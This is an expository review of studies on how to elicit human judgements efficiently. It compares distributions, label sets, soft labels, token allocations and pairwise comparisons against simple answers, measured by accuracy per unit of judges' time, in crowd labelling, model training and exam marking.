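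Asking for a distribution can still reduce some errors in this situation. Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024), in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, asked people to estimate past hotel prices in Rome without showing them any prices. Some participants first had to say whether the average was above or below $134, and others whether it was above or below $546. Such a number, called an anchor, tends to pull later estimates towards it. The gap between the two groups' average estimates was 2.4 times as large when people stated the mean as when they gave a distribution.

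This is a fairer test of what happens outside the laboratory than showing people the answer first. The distributions still shifted towards the anchor, though, and both anchors made them narrower than those from people who saw no anchor. Holm and colleagues suggest that a distribution may be less susceptible to anchoring because it resembles the anchor less than a single price does. The scale on the form may also act as a competing hint.

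Rothschild (2012), in *Expectations*, asked participants to estimate quantities with real answers: calories in food, concert ticket prices, petrol prices, cinema takings and unemployment rates. Everyone first gave a best guess. Then 120 people distributed 100 points over nine bins centred on their own guess, while 129 rated their confidence on a four-point scale and stated an 80% range. The stated ranges contained the truth 60% of the time, and those computed from the bins 58% of the time. The advantage of computed ranges had disappeared, possibly because bins centred on the judge's own guess give no clue to the right answer.

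The bins seemed more useful for telling good guesses from bad ones. Rothschild calls a judge's precision "revealed" when it comes from the width of their distribution rather than from a statement about confidence. For each question, he ranked judges by precision and by the error of their best guess. With revealed precision, the least precise judge's expected error rank was 0.23 higher than the most precise judge's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was 0.15 with stated ranges and 0.04 with confidence ratings, and the latter is indistinguishable from zero.

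Revealed precision is therefore only weakly informative, accounting for about 5% of the variation in error ranks. Its 0.08 advantage over stated ranges could easily be due to chance, because each figure has a standard error of 0.04. When Rothschild compared different answers from the same person, the figures were almost equal, at 0.26 for distributions and 0.23 for ranges.

The means of the distributions also seemed to improve on the best guesses. The combination that best predicted the truth gave the computed mean a weight of 68% and the best guess 32%. The standard error was 22 percentage points, so equal weights would also fit the data. For calories, concert tickets and cinema takings, the computed means or medians tended to be higher than the best guesses, which suggests that people had ignored a long upper tail when guessing. But people always gave the distribution second, so it also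 benefited from a second round of thought.

An asker can use revealed precision to give some judges more influence. Rothschild weighted each computed mean by one divided by the variance of the judge's distribution. If one judge expects a meal to have 500 calories with a standard deviation of 50, and another expects 800 with a standard deviation of 100, the first gets four times the weight, and the combined forecast is 560 instead of the unweighted 650. With some tuning of the weights for each subject, such forecasts accounted for 88% of the variation in the true calorie counts, compared with 59% for the median best guess. For the other four subjects, the two methods were within four percentage points of each other. Each subject had only nine or ten questions, so tuning may have made the weighted forecasts look more accurate than they were.

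Respondents needed more time to produce these gains, averaging 13.1 minutes for five questions with distributions and 7.6 minutes with ranges and confidence ratings. Rothschild accepts that ranges will sometimes be the better choice. In crowd labelling, full distributions can even be less accurate than simpler answers.

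## Which format gives the most accuracy for an hour of judges' time?

Detailed answers take longer than simple ones, so a fixed amount of judges' time yields either many simple answers or fewer detailed ones. Suppose a crowd worker needs 20 seconds to name one label for a photograph and 25 seconds to mark every plausible label. In an hour, the worker can provide 180 single labels or 144 sets of labels. Asking for sets is the better choice only if 144 sets give a more accurate result than 180 single labels.

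Chung and colleagues made this kind of comparison for photographs of ambiguous faces. They wanted to use only a few answers to estimate how the whole group's answers were distributed.

### Eight ways to label a face

The researchers took the 40 most ambiguous images from a collection of 2,052 photographs of facial expressions. Workers labelled each face on a five-step scale from negative to positive emotion, using one of four formats:

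- one label
- every label that seemed possible
- every label that seemed possible, ranked by plausibility
- 100 tokens divided among the five labels

Half of the workers gave their own view and the other half estimated what 100 other workers would choose, which made eight conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 1,960 workers to one condition. Each worker labelled five faces, and the researchers collected 30 answers per face in every condition, or 9,600 in all. Workers earned $1.20 regardless of their answers, so the payment rule did not reward leaving labels out.

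Another 500 workers supplied the reference, 50 single labels for each face. To compare an answer with it, the researchers turned the answer into weights that add up to one. Labels in a set got equal weights, and labels in a ranking got weights in the proportions 5, 4, 3 and so on. The researchers calculated the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total movement, measured as weight multiplied by steps, that turns one distribution into the other. If the reference is split evenly between two neighbouring labels, a worker who names only one of them has a distance of 0.5, because half of the weight has to move one step, while a worker who marks both has a distance of zero.

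The reference was uncertain too. When the researchers redrew 50 labels at random from each face's reference answers, the new distribution differed from the original by an average of 0.11.

### Sets beat single labels, and tokens did not

Individual answers in every richer format were closer to the reference than single labels were. Sets of labels that workers thought others would choose did best, beating single labels by 0.55 standard deviations. Among workers who gave their own view, sets, rankings and tokens did not differ significantly in accuracy. Among those who estimated other people's choices, tokens were significantly less accurate than sets or rankings.

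The richer formats also took longer, so Chung and colleagues compared how accurate each format was in the time needed to collect four single labels. Only sets beat single labels. Rankings and tokens gave extra detail, but not enough to make up for the extra time they took.

The researchers then counted how many sets were needed to outperform ten single labels. Six sets of labels that workers thought others would choose were enough, and took 21.4% less time. With labels that workers themselves thought possible, eight sets were enough, but they saved only 3.2% of the time. If a single label takes one unit of time, each of the six sets took 10 × (1 − 0.214) / 6 = 1.31 units, and each of the eight took 10 × (1 − 0.032) / 8 = 1.21 units.

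The time savings are approximate because the number of sets must be a whole number. If seven sets had been needed instead of six, the saving would have been 8.3%. If nine own-view sets had been needed instead of eight, they would have taken 8.9% longer than the single labels. In pairwise tests with ten or more answers per format, sets still beat tokens but were no longer significantly better than single labels. The savings come from a separate test that allowed for differences between faces.

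Chung and colleagues recommend asking workers about other people's choices, but their evidence is mixed. Asking about others made individual sets more accurate, perhaps because a worker who is sure of one label can still think of others that people might choose. It did not significantly improve single labels, rankings or tokens. When the researchers held total time constant, it made no significant difference even for sets.

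### Why the tokens did worse

Tokens could in principle reproduce the reference exactly, which no other format could do for an uneven split. To find out what went wrong, the researchers checked the labels workers chose, then the order of those labels, then their weights.

Workers who used tokens chose the right labels about as well as workers who marked sets, and put them in the right order about as well as workers who gave rankings. When workers gave their own views, the average correlation with the reference order was 0.58 for tokens and 0.60 for rankings.

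Chung and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly workers spread their tokens. For five labels, it is 0 when the weights are equal and 0.8 when one label has all the tokens. The average in both token conditions was 0.62, the same as for a split of 65, 25 and 10 tokens. The workers' average hardly depended on the face, and was only about 0.01 higher when the coefficient of the face's reference was 0.1 higher.

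Workers who gave their own view may have been right to concentrate their tokens, since a person can be fairly sure of an answer even when the group is divided. Workers who estimated how 100 people would split should have spread their tokens to reflect any division, but they concentrated them just as much.

A judge can choose the right labels, put them in the right order and still lose accuracy by adding numbers, as the example of the crowd worker and the big cat shows. The table gives the squared distance between her belief and several possible reports, which is also how much each report would lower her expected score under the quadratic rule.

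| Report | Leopard | Jaguar | Cheetah | Lion | Squared distance from belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her belief | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Mode alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.315 |
| Equal weights on the support | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.082 |
| Mildly skewed numbers | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.061 |
| Strongly skewed numbers | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.137 |

The judge's probabilities are useful if she overstates her confidence in leopard only a little. If she overstates it a lot, the asker would do better to ignore the probabilities and give equal weight to the three labels she used. The more probability she puts on leopard, the closer her report comes to a single label, which she could have given in less time.

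Chung and colleagues suggest that people notice possible interpretations one after another and then look for confirmation of the first, so they give it too much weight. Marking a set of labels would avoid this, since every marked label counts equally. But the researchers did not record the order workers chose labels in, so they could not test the idea.

### When single labels catch up

Equal weights are a good guess when the asker has few answers, but collecting more sets may not correct them. Suppose 55% of a group would choose leopard, 30% jaguar and 15% cheetah, and every judge knows that each label has some supporters. Every judge will then mark all three labels when asked which ones others would choose. Equal weights give each label a third, so the squared distance from the true shares is 0.082 whether the asker collects one set or a thousand.

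Single labels start out much worse, but their errors shrink as more come in. For a random sample from the group, the expected squared distance is:

(1 − sum of the squared shares) / (number of labels)

The squared shares add up to 0.415, so the expected distance is 0.585 for one label, 0.084 for seven and 0.073 for eight. One set is therefore about as accurate as seven single labels, but eight single labels are more accurate than any number of identical sets. Real judges mark different sets, and a label that more people mark is probably more popular, so the average of many sets contains some information about the shares. The general pattern still fits the experiment, where the gap between sets and single labels narrowed as the number of answers grew.

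The result also depends on the reference, which Chung and colleagues built from single labels. A large enough number of single own-view labels was therefore bound to match it, but the other formats were not. This is fair if the asker wants to know what people would say when allowed only one answer, but unfair to tokens if the asker wants to know what people believe, because judges who are all unsure may still all name the same label.

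The time savings are the least certain part of the result, because every worker had to write a reason for every answer. If the recorded times include this writing, as seems likely, they make the formats look closer in speed than they would be in ordinary labelling work. If writing takes the same time in every format, the 21.4% saving disappears when writing takes up more than about 53% of the time for a single label, and the 3.2% saving disappears when it takes up more than 16%.

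Writing may well have taken up that much of the time. The workers who supplied the reference earned $0.90 for five faces, or $13.74 an hour, which works out at 47 seconds per face, including the instructions and a written reason for each label. Workers who only click on a label are much faster.

The result also applies only to some kinds of task. The researchers chose the most ambiguous faces, and among these the richer formats helped more when the reference was more evenly divided. They also caution that the workers' disagreement should come mainly from the image. If it comes from political bias or a lack of specialist knowledge, workers may be poor at estimating what others would say.

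### Percentages from six people or single labels from 51

Developers often train image-recognition models on one label per image, but a model can also learn from a soft label, which gives a probability for each possible class. In 2019, Peterson and colleagues made soft labels for a standard collection of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, by collecting about 51 single labels for each image. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), Collins, Bhatt and Weller tested whether about six people per image could replace the 51 if each gave a more detailed answer.

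The researchers recruited 248 people to label 1,000 of the images, mostly ones on which the earlier labellers had disagreed. Participants named the most probable class and gave a percentage for it, and could do the same for a second class. They also ticked every class that the image definitely did not show. The researchers divided any remaining probability equally among the classes that were still possible.

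The crowd worker could convey her whole belief this way by giving leopard 55% and jaguar 30% and ruling out lion, which leaves 15% for cheetah. With ten classes, the remainder usually has to cover several of them, and the researchers assume it is split equally. The instructions also told participants to consider how 100 crowd workers might respond, so the percentages may mix participants' own beliefs with their estimates of the group's answers.

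A detailed answer took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a single label in the earlier project. Six detailed answers therefore took about 192 seconds per image, while 51 single labels took about 92 seconds. The 1.8-second figure excludes the earlier labellers' training, but it is realistic for simple clicks. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports averages of 1.73 to 2.28 seconds for single responses about objects in images.

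Collins and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network on 7,000 images, 900 of which had the new labels, and tested them on 3,000 others. Lower is better for all three measures in the table. Cross-entropy penalises a network for giving low probability to classes that people chose. Calibration error is the gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right. The last column shows errors after the image has been changed slightly to fool the network.

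| Labels for the 900 images | Labelling time per image | Cross-entropy | Calibration error | Loss after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 single labels | about 92 seconds | 1.293 | 0.194 | 8.58 |
| Six detailed answers | about 192 seconds | 1.281 | 0.184 | 8.41 |
| Two classes from each of six people, equally weighted | about 77 seconds (estimate) | 1.300 | 0.180 | 8.64 |
| Original label, softened automatically | none | 1.368 | 0.175 | 6.97 |

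The first two rows are practically equal, since the margins of error for cross-entropy are at least 0.06. Six people could therefore replace 51, but they needed twice as much time in total. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether their labels have any advantage once time is counted.

For the third row, the researchers ignored the percentages and gave equal weight to the two classes each participant had named. They concluded that the percentages help, but the differences are small compared with the margins of error. When they tested against 100 of their own soft labels instead, cross-entropy was 2.355 (±0.14) with all the details and 2.448 (±0.15) with equal weights. As in the experiment with faces, most of the benefit seems to come from knowing which labels a person considers plausible.

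If so, two classes without percentages would give the most accuracy per hour of the three formats, since they would take less time than 51 single labels. But nobody timed this format. The researchers assumed that each of the five parts of a detailed answer took 6.4 seconds, so two choices would take 12.8 seconds. Without percentages to think about, judges might choose faster than that, or less carefully.

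The labels in the last row required no extra human work. A computer took 5% of the probability from each image's original label and spread it evenly over all ten classes. These labels did best on two of the three measures but worse than the human soft labels on cross-entropy, and much worse (2.674) when the test used the researchers' own soft labels.

Performance after training is also an insensitive way to compare formats. In an earlier round of training, the researchers labelled the 900 images with 10% for each of the ten classes, which gives a network no information about what the images show. The calibration error was 0.203, the same as with the labels from six people. Cross-entropy did differ, at 1.60 with the uniform labels and 1.37 with the human ones. Since the test barely distinguished human labels from uninformative ones, it is unlikely to detect whether 55% was a better answer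 than 60%.

Inconsistency in each person's answers doesn't seem to have been the main problem. When participants saw two of the images a second time, only about 7% of them changed their most probable class, and the rest moved its probability by 6% on average. They may have remembered their first answers, however, since each saw only 27 images.

Detailed answers had a clearer advantage when very few people labeled each image. With one person per image, the loss after an attack was 12.6 for detailed answers and 19.2 for single labels. In the 32 seconds needed for one detailed answer, an asker could have collected 17 single labels, but only by finding 17 people. That may be impossible if the judges must be doctors, or if the aim is to adapt a program to one visually impaired user. However, *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) argues that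 people find it hard to give accurate percentages, so collecting percentages may still require several annotators.

### Yes, no or unsure for each label

Judges can also sort every label into one of three groups, a format between marking a set and giving percentages. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, asked 480 people to look at images of digits and answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. They avoided percentages because people tend to be bad at putting numbers on their own confidence, and checklists because survey research has found that respondents often tick the first plausible option and give the rest little thought. Requiring an answer for every digit makes people consider each one at least briefly.

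The researchers counted "yes" as 1 and "unsure" as one half, then scaled each person's answers to add up to one. If the crowd worker answers "yes" for leopard, "unsure" for jaguar and cheetah, and "no" for lion, her answers become 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The squared distance from her belief is 0.015, compared with 0.082 for equal weights. But she might answer "unsure" for all three, since she is only 55% confident in leopard, and her answers would then give no more information than a set. The result depends on how sure a person must be to say "yes", which probably varies between people.

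Participants labelled about 70 images in a median time of 14.6 minutes, or 12.5 seconds per image. With about six people labelling each image, the total per image is 75 seconds, somewhat less than the 90 seconds that 50 single labels would take at 1.8 seconds each. This comparison is rough because nobody timed single labels for the same images.

Collecting several answers can improve a model by correcting wrong labels, even if the model never learns how people disagreed. To separate this effect from the effect of learning the disagreement, Pavlovic and colleagues trained some networks on the majority label and others on the full soft label from the same people. The images were ordinary handwritten digits and computer-generated blends of two digits. The table shows results for LeNet, the most accurate of their three networks, on images where people disagreed. Divergence is the Kullback–Leibler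 measure of mismatch between the network's probabilities and the human soft labels.

| Training labels | Accuracy, handwritten | Divergence, handwritten | Accuracy, blended | Divergence, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 73.7% | 1.66 | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Soft label, "unsure" counts as half | 76.6% | 0.67 | 65.1% | 0.48 |
| Soft label, "unsure" counts as "yes" | 77.2% | 0.66 | 65.5% | 0.47 |

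Soft labels made the networks somewhat more accurate and brought their probabilities much closer to the human answers. Counting "unsure" as a full "yes" worked just as well as counting it as half. The networks therefore benefited from knowing which digits people had not ruled out, with no measurable gain from separating "yes" from "unsure".

The researchers conclude that about six careful answers per image are enough, and that 50 are not strictly necessary. Their experiment supports the claim that six such answers improve a model. But every judge used the same format, so the experiment doesn't show that this format is a better use of time than single labels, sets or percentages. The test labels were also collected in that format, which may have favoured networks trained on it.

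### Why the experiments disagree

The apparent value of a richer format depends heavily on how long the simple one takes. A set took 1.2 to 1.3 times as long as a single label in the experiment with faces, while a detailed answer took 18 times as long in the comparison by Collins and colleagues. Their format was more demanding, but their single labels were also much quicker because the judges did not have to explain each choice. If a single label takes 1.8 seconds, ten take 18 seconds, so six sets would save time only if each took less than 3 seconds. For tasks that begin with reading a long document or studying a medical scan, the extra seconds to mark a second label would matter far less.

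The ranking of formats can also depend on how accuracy is measured. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) compares models trained on definite labels with models trained on soft labels, including some weighted by how intense people thought each emotion was. Definite labels were best for identifying the right emotions, while intensity-weighted labels were best for predicting the distribution of people's answers. The benefit of intensity ratings depended on how consistently people used the scale.

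Probabilities may be more useful when there is a right answer and some judges know more than others. In *dopanim* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2024), 20 people used sliders to show how likely it was that a photograph showed each of 15 easily confused kinds of animal. Like other judges, they were overconfident when they felt very sure, but their more confident answers were still right more often. Weighting people's votes by the slider values raised the accuracy of a model trained on the results from 80.3% to 81.1%. The gain reached 9 percentage points when the researchers deliberately kept only the worst answer for each image. With one randomly chosen answer per image, weighting lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, about the margin of error.

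If one judge is 90% sure of leopard and another is 40% sure of jaguar, that is some reason to believe the first judge, even if both numbers are too high. Confidence ratings don't help predict the distribution of a group's answers, though, because a hesitant judge's label counts as much as a confident judge's. Herde and colleagues did not test whether collecting more single labels in the time taken by the sliders would have worked better, so they showed a gain per answer but not per hour.

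An asker who wants the right answer can also use the extra time to have judges predict what others will say. The "surprisingly popular" method asks people for their own answer and this prediction, then chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% of people wrongly say "yes" and expect 90% to agree with them. The other 40% say "no" but expect 60% to say "yes". The average prediction for "yes" is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%. Only 60% actually say "yes", so the method correctly chooses "no".

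Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, tested whether simple predictions are enough for this. They had 720 crowd workers compare four countries by population, four films by takings or four paintings by price. Some workers named only the top item and others ranked all four. Some formats also asked workers to predict the most common answer or rank the likely answers of others, while the rest asked for no prediction. Adding a prediction took more time, and ranking took longer than naming one answer, but workers rated all six formats about equally difficult.

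Two of the formats took similar amounts of time, so comparing them shows where extra effort is most useful. Results were significantly more accurate when workers named their own top item and ranked the likely answers of others than when they ranked the items themselves and predicted only the most common top choice. Workers' own answers and their predictions were each about as accurate as random guesses, and became useful only when the researchers combined them.

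This method also worked well with sets in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2024), which tested nine formats with 432 workers. The workers saw five items at a time and, in some conditions, marked the top two or three without ranking them. The only format that took significantly longer per question required workers to choose three items and then rank the likely answers of others. Unlike the workers who labelled faces, these workers had to give their own answers as well as estimate other people's, because the method depends on the difference between the two.

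## Is choosing between two options less noisy than giving each a score?

Tokens and percentages seemed to lose accuracy because judges had to express their opinions as numbers, which comparisons avoid. In theory, though, comparisons should never be more informative than scores. Suppose a crowd worker estimates that San Francisco is 1,500 miles from Austin and that Charlotte is 800 miles from Boston. The estimates show which pair the worker thinks is farther apart, but that ordering alone isn't enough to recover the estimates.

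The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes this argument general. If someone produces a report using only a set of scores, then:

(information about the truth in the report) ≤ (information about the truth in the scores)

Sorting, rounding or averaging scores can lose information but can't add any. So if judges compare two options just by scoring each and picking the higher, it is better to collect the scores unless comparisons are quicker.

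### Seven tasks

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether people's comparisons behave like sorted scores. They ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 100 people in each. They randomly assigned each participant either to give each item a number or to choose between items in pairs. They then converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive scores from the same person was higher.

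Five of the tasks had right answers, so the researchers could count how often people put two items in the wrong order. The tasks on product taglines and the relevance of image-search results had no right answers, so their "error" is how often participants disagreed with one another. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) later published revised figures in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, and the 2016 journal version repeats them.

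| Task | Compared, 2014 | Scored and sorted, 2014 | Compared, revised | Scored and sorted, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Number of misspelled words | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Taglines (disagreement) | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |
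| Search results (disagreement) | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |

In the 2014 figures, comparisons had less error on every task. The revision cut the gap for distances from 29 points to 3 and reversed the result for taglines. That left comparisons with less error on six of the seven tasks, which would happen at least 6% of the time if the two formats were equally noisy. The 11-point gap for circles is probably real. The nine-point gap for piano notes is more than twice its standard error if we treat every answer as independent, which is a generous assumption. The gaps for ages, distances and spelling could easily be due to chance.

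### Why the theorem still holds

Lower error in comparisons doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, which applies only if people derive their comparisons from the scores they would have reported. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two items by first scoring each one. For example, to score a circle, a participant had to estimate what fraction of a box it filled, but to compare two circles, the participant only had to see which was bigger.

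The results would also fit a person who does form a private estimate of each item but reports it inaccurately. Someone who thinks two people are about 41 and 43 years old may write 40 for both, even though they could have said who looked older.

Seeing two items together can also cancel errors that affect both. Suppose a judge sees separate photographs of two people, aged 40 and 44, and estimates their ages with independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years. Sorting the estimates gives the wrong order 29% of the time. If the judge sees both photographs at once, half of the error variance might come from something that affects them equally, such as a passing impression that everyone looks young. The judge would then pick the wrong person as older only 21% of the time.

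The researchers sorted each person's scores separately, so a constant habit, such as overestimating every age by five years, could not have caused the extra errors. Such habits do matter when scores from different people are combined, because some people rate everything high, so the experiments may understate the advantage of comparisons.

The treatment of ties works in the opposite direction. When a participant gave two items the same score, the researchers counted half an error, the average result of tossing a coin. Participants who compared items had to choose, so they could use even a faint impression. Suppose 20% of scored pairs are ties and 10% of the rest are in the wrong order. The error rate is then 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 18%, and more than half of it comes from ties. A finer scale might remove much of the error from ties. Ties were probably common for taglines, which participants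 scored from 0 to 10, and for counts of misspelled words.

Disagreement is also a doubtful measure of error. Two people who prefer different taglines may both be reporting their tastes accurately, and people may agree because they all make the same mistake. If the disagreement rate is the chance that two random participants choose differently, it would be 50% if everyone guessed. The revised rates of 44% and 42% would then mean that people agreed about taglines in both formats only slightly more often than if they had guessed.

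### Time per task and time per answer

Participants who scored items took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long to finish, according to the revised figures, but they also had to give more answers. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) lists the number of responses in six of the experiments. The experiment with ten photographs had 225 direct comparisons and 275 comparisons derived from scores. If each person accounted for five, then 45 people compared and 55 scored, which adds up to the 100 participants. The same calculation gives 100 people in four of the other experiments and 97 in the spelling experiment. Because each derived comparison uses two scores, people who compared items seem to have given half as many answers as people who scored them.

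| Task | Whole task, comparing | Whole task, scoring | Comparisons or scores per person | Time per comparison | Time per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 31 s | 70 s | 5 or 10 | 6.2 s | 7.0 s |
| Distances | 84 s | 144 s | 8 or 16 | 10.5 s | 9.0 s |
| Spelling | 316 s | 525 s | 4 or 8 | 79 s | 66 s |
| Piano notes | 66 s | 134 s | 5 or 10 | 13.2 s | 13.4 s |
| Taglines | 251 s | 342 s | 5 or 10 | 50 s | 34 s |
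| Search results | 105 s | 185 s | 10 or 20 | 10.5 s | 9.3 s |

So a comparison took about as long as a score, and longer in four of the six tasks. The 2014 paper gave 305 seconds for scoring distances and 144 seconds for comparing spelling, which would make comparisons much quicker than scores in both tasks. But 144 seconds is the revised time for scoring distances, so the 2014 table may have had some numbers in the wrong cells.

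Comparisons are still faster if the asker only wants to know who is older in each of five pairs, since five comparisons take 31 seconds and ten scores take 70. But the ten scores also put all ten people in order, which the five comparisons can't do because they don't link one pair to another. Ten people can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and 21 comparisons can distinguish at most 2,097,152 of them, so a judge may need at least 22 comparisons to sort everyone. At 6.2 seconds each, that would take 136 seconds, nearly twice as long as giving ten scores. The extra time would be worthwhile only if the comparisons were sufficiently less noisy.

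### Testing whether the answers differ

Rastogi and colleagues used the same data to test whether direct comparisons follow the same pattern as sorted scores. For each pair of items, they compared how often people put one item above the other in the two formats. They added up the differences, with an allowance for chance, then repeatedly shuffled the responses between formats to see how often chance alone produced a total as large.

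| Data | p-value |
|---|---|
| All six tasks combined | 0.003 |
| Ages | 0.001 |
| Taglines | 0.083 |
| Search results | 0.187 |
| Piano notes | 0.514 |
| Spelling | 0.657 |
| Distances | 0.75 |

The combined result is good evidence that people don't always compare as if they were sorting scores. The test doesn't use the right answers, so it can't show whether comparisons are more accurate. The p-value may also be too small, because the shuffling treated several responses from one person as independent.

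Only the age task showed a significant difference on its own. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the formats differ more on subjective tasks, in which they include ages, taglines and search results. But a person's age has a right answer, and the result may instead reflect how often participants judged each pair. The pairs of photographs did not link all ten people, so participants probably saw the same few pairs repeatedly. Having many responses for each pair would make a difference easier to detect. The test found no significant difference for piano notes, despite the nine-point gap in error, so a high p-value doesn't show that the two formats are equivalent.

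For distances, the high p-value makes the revised error rate of 20% seem more likely than the original 46%, because with about 400 responses in each format, the test should have detected a gap as large as 17% against 46%. However, when Shah and colleagues pooled the scores of five people, the resulting order agreed so poorly with the true one that about 46% of all pairs must have been wrong, even though pooling should have made the order more accurate than one person's. The pooled result is the same in the 2014 and 2015 papers, so the researchers may have corrected an error in the individual results but not in the pooled one. The distance results therefore deserve little weight until someone explains the discrepancy.

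### Words, captions and pictures

Other researchers have measured noise by checking whether repeated judgements agree. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked crowd workers how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. They collected ratings from −4 to 4 and also used best-worst scaling, in which a worker sees four terms and picks the most positive and the most negative. A worker who picks "superb" and "awful" from a group that also contains "fine" and "dull" has ordered five of the six possible pairs, all except "fine" and "dull".

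A term's best-worst score is the percentage of times workers chose it as most positive minus the percentage as most negative. To test reliability, the researchers repeatedly split the answers into random halves, calculated scores from each half and correlated the two rankings. With the same number of answers, the average correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling needed three answers per term to reach 0.95, while ratings needed ten.

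The gap was much larger for positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17. Workers may struggle to place such a phrase on a scale but still see that it is more positive than "awful". When workers rated the same term twice, minutes or days apart, 37% of the ratings changed, by an average of 1.27 points.

Comparing equal numbers of answers favours best-worst scaling, because a worker reads four terms and makes two choices for each best-worst answer. That answer has 12 possible values, so it carries at most 3.6 bits, compared with 3.2 bits for a nine-point rating. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not compare the mental effort of the two formats. Three best-worst answers were as reliable as ten ratings, so best-worst scaling would save time at that level of reliability if each answer took less than 3.3 times as long as a rating.

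The design may also make best-worst scaling look more reliable than it is, because both halves of the data contained answers about the same groups of four terms. If a mildly positive word happens to appear mostly with very positive ones, it will score too low in both halves, and this shared error will make the halves agree more closely. Each term appeared in eight groups, which should reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Ratings have no such groups, so a fairer test would use different groups in each half.

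Two studies from 2026 also found that judges agree more when they compare options. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people rated image captions or compared them. Comparing was faster, and people agreed with each other more in their direct comparisons than in comparisons derived from their ratings. This study is similar to the test on Mechanical Turk, but with only eight people, one or two careless raters could have a large effect on the results.

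In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality by comparing items in pairs and by scoring them individually. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 for the comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 for the scores. One expert gave the lowest or highest score (1 or 5) to only 10% of items, and another to 81%. Averaging such scores gives more influence to experts who use the ends of the scale, even if they see no larger differences between items than their colleagues do.

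Individual habits still affected the comparisons. The experts could declare a tie, and individual experts' share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group, possibly because they skipped differences that others could see. The higher agreement also doesn't prove that comparisons were more accurate, because there was no independent right answer to check them against.

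### When marks do as well as comparisons

In education, comparative judgement means having examiners compare pairs of students' work and using a statistical model to turn their choices into scores. As *The concurrent validity of comparative judgement outcomes compared with marks* explains, its supporters believe it works because people are better at relative than absolute judgements. The strongest evidence against this explanation comes from Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*

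Benton and Gallacher used 150 English essays of about 500 words from GCSEs, the exams that students in England usually take at 16. Seventeen examiners had marked every essay out of 40, and two other groups had compared essays in pairs. Benton and Gallacher judged each method by how well its scores correlated with the same students' results in other English assessments.

Comparative judgement beat a single examiner's mark, but each essay had been compared 13 or 14 times. Part of its advantage also came from the statistical model. Benton and Gallacher adjusted the marks for differences in how examiners used the scale, for example by subtracting each examiner's average and dividing by their standard deviation. This removed almost half of the advantage of comparing random pairs, and all of the advantage of an adaptive version in which software chose the pairs as judging went on.

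Benton and Gallacher then replaced the judges' comparisons with artificial ones based on examiners' marks. For each pair of essays a judge had compared, they took the marks that one of the 17 examiners had given and declared the essay with the higher mark the winner, choosing at random if the marks were equal. They fed these comparisons into the same kind of model, and the resulting scores predicted the students' other results about as well as scores from real comparisons did. They concluded that the number of judgements could explain any advantage of comparative judgement.

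The Mechanical Turk experiments used the same conversion but had the opposite result. The examiners who gave marks had never marked this exam paper before, while those who compared essays had, so experience doesn't explain why the marks did so well. One possible reason is that examiners have a detailed mark scheme that defines what a score means, whereas a crowd worker has to decide alone what 60 out of 100 means for a search result.

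The measure of quality may also have hidden a difference. Combining 13 judgements averages out much of the noise in each one, so judgements that were clearly noisier might still produce similar final scores. The other results were available for only 121 to 128 students, too few to detect a small difference in correlations.

Sorted marks may be as good as comparisons but less efficient. A comparison took an average of 3.5 minutes, roughly the time needed to read both essays. Benton and Gallacher estimated from a questionnaire that marking one essay took about 7 minutes. Each essay was in an average of 13.4 comparisons, and each comparison covered two essays, so the comparisons took 13.4 × 3.5 / 2 = 23 minutes per essay. The same number of marks would take 94 minutes. However, an exam board that marks each essay once spends only 7 minutes per essay, so switching to this many comparisons would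 more than triple its examiners' work.

Benton and Gallacher also conclude that the usual reliability statistic is biased upwards when software chooses pairs adaptively, which casts doubt on some high reliability figures for comparative judgement. In their study, the statistic was 0.97 for adaptive pairs and 0.72 for random pairs, but scores from the random pairs predicted students' other results better.

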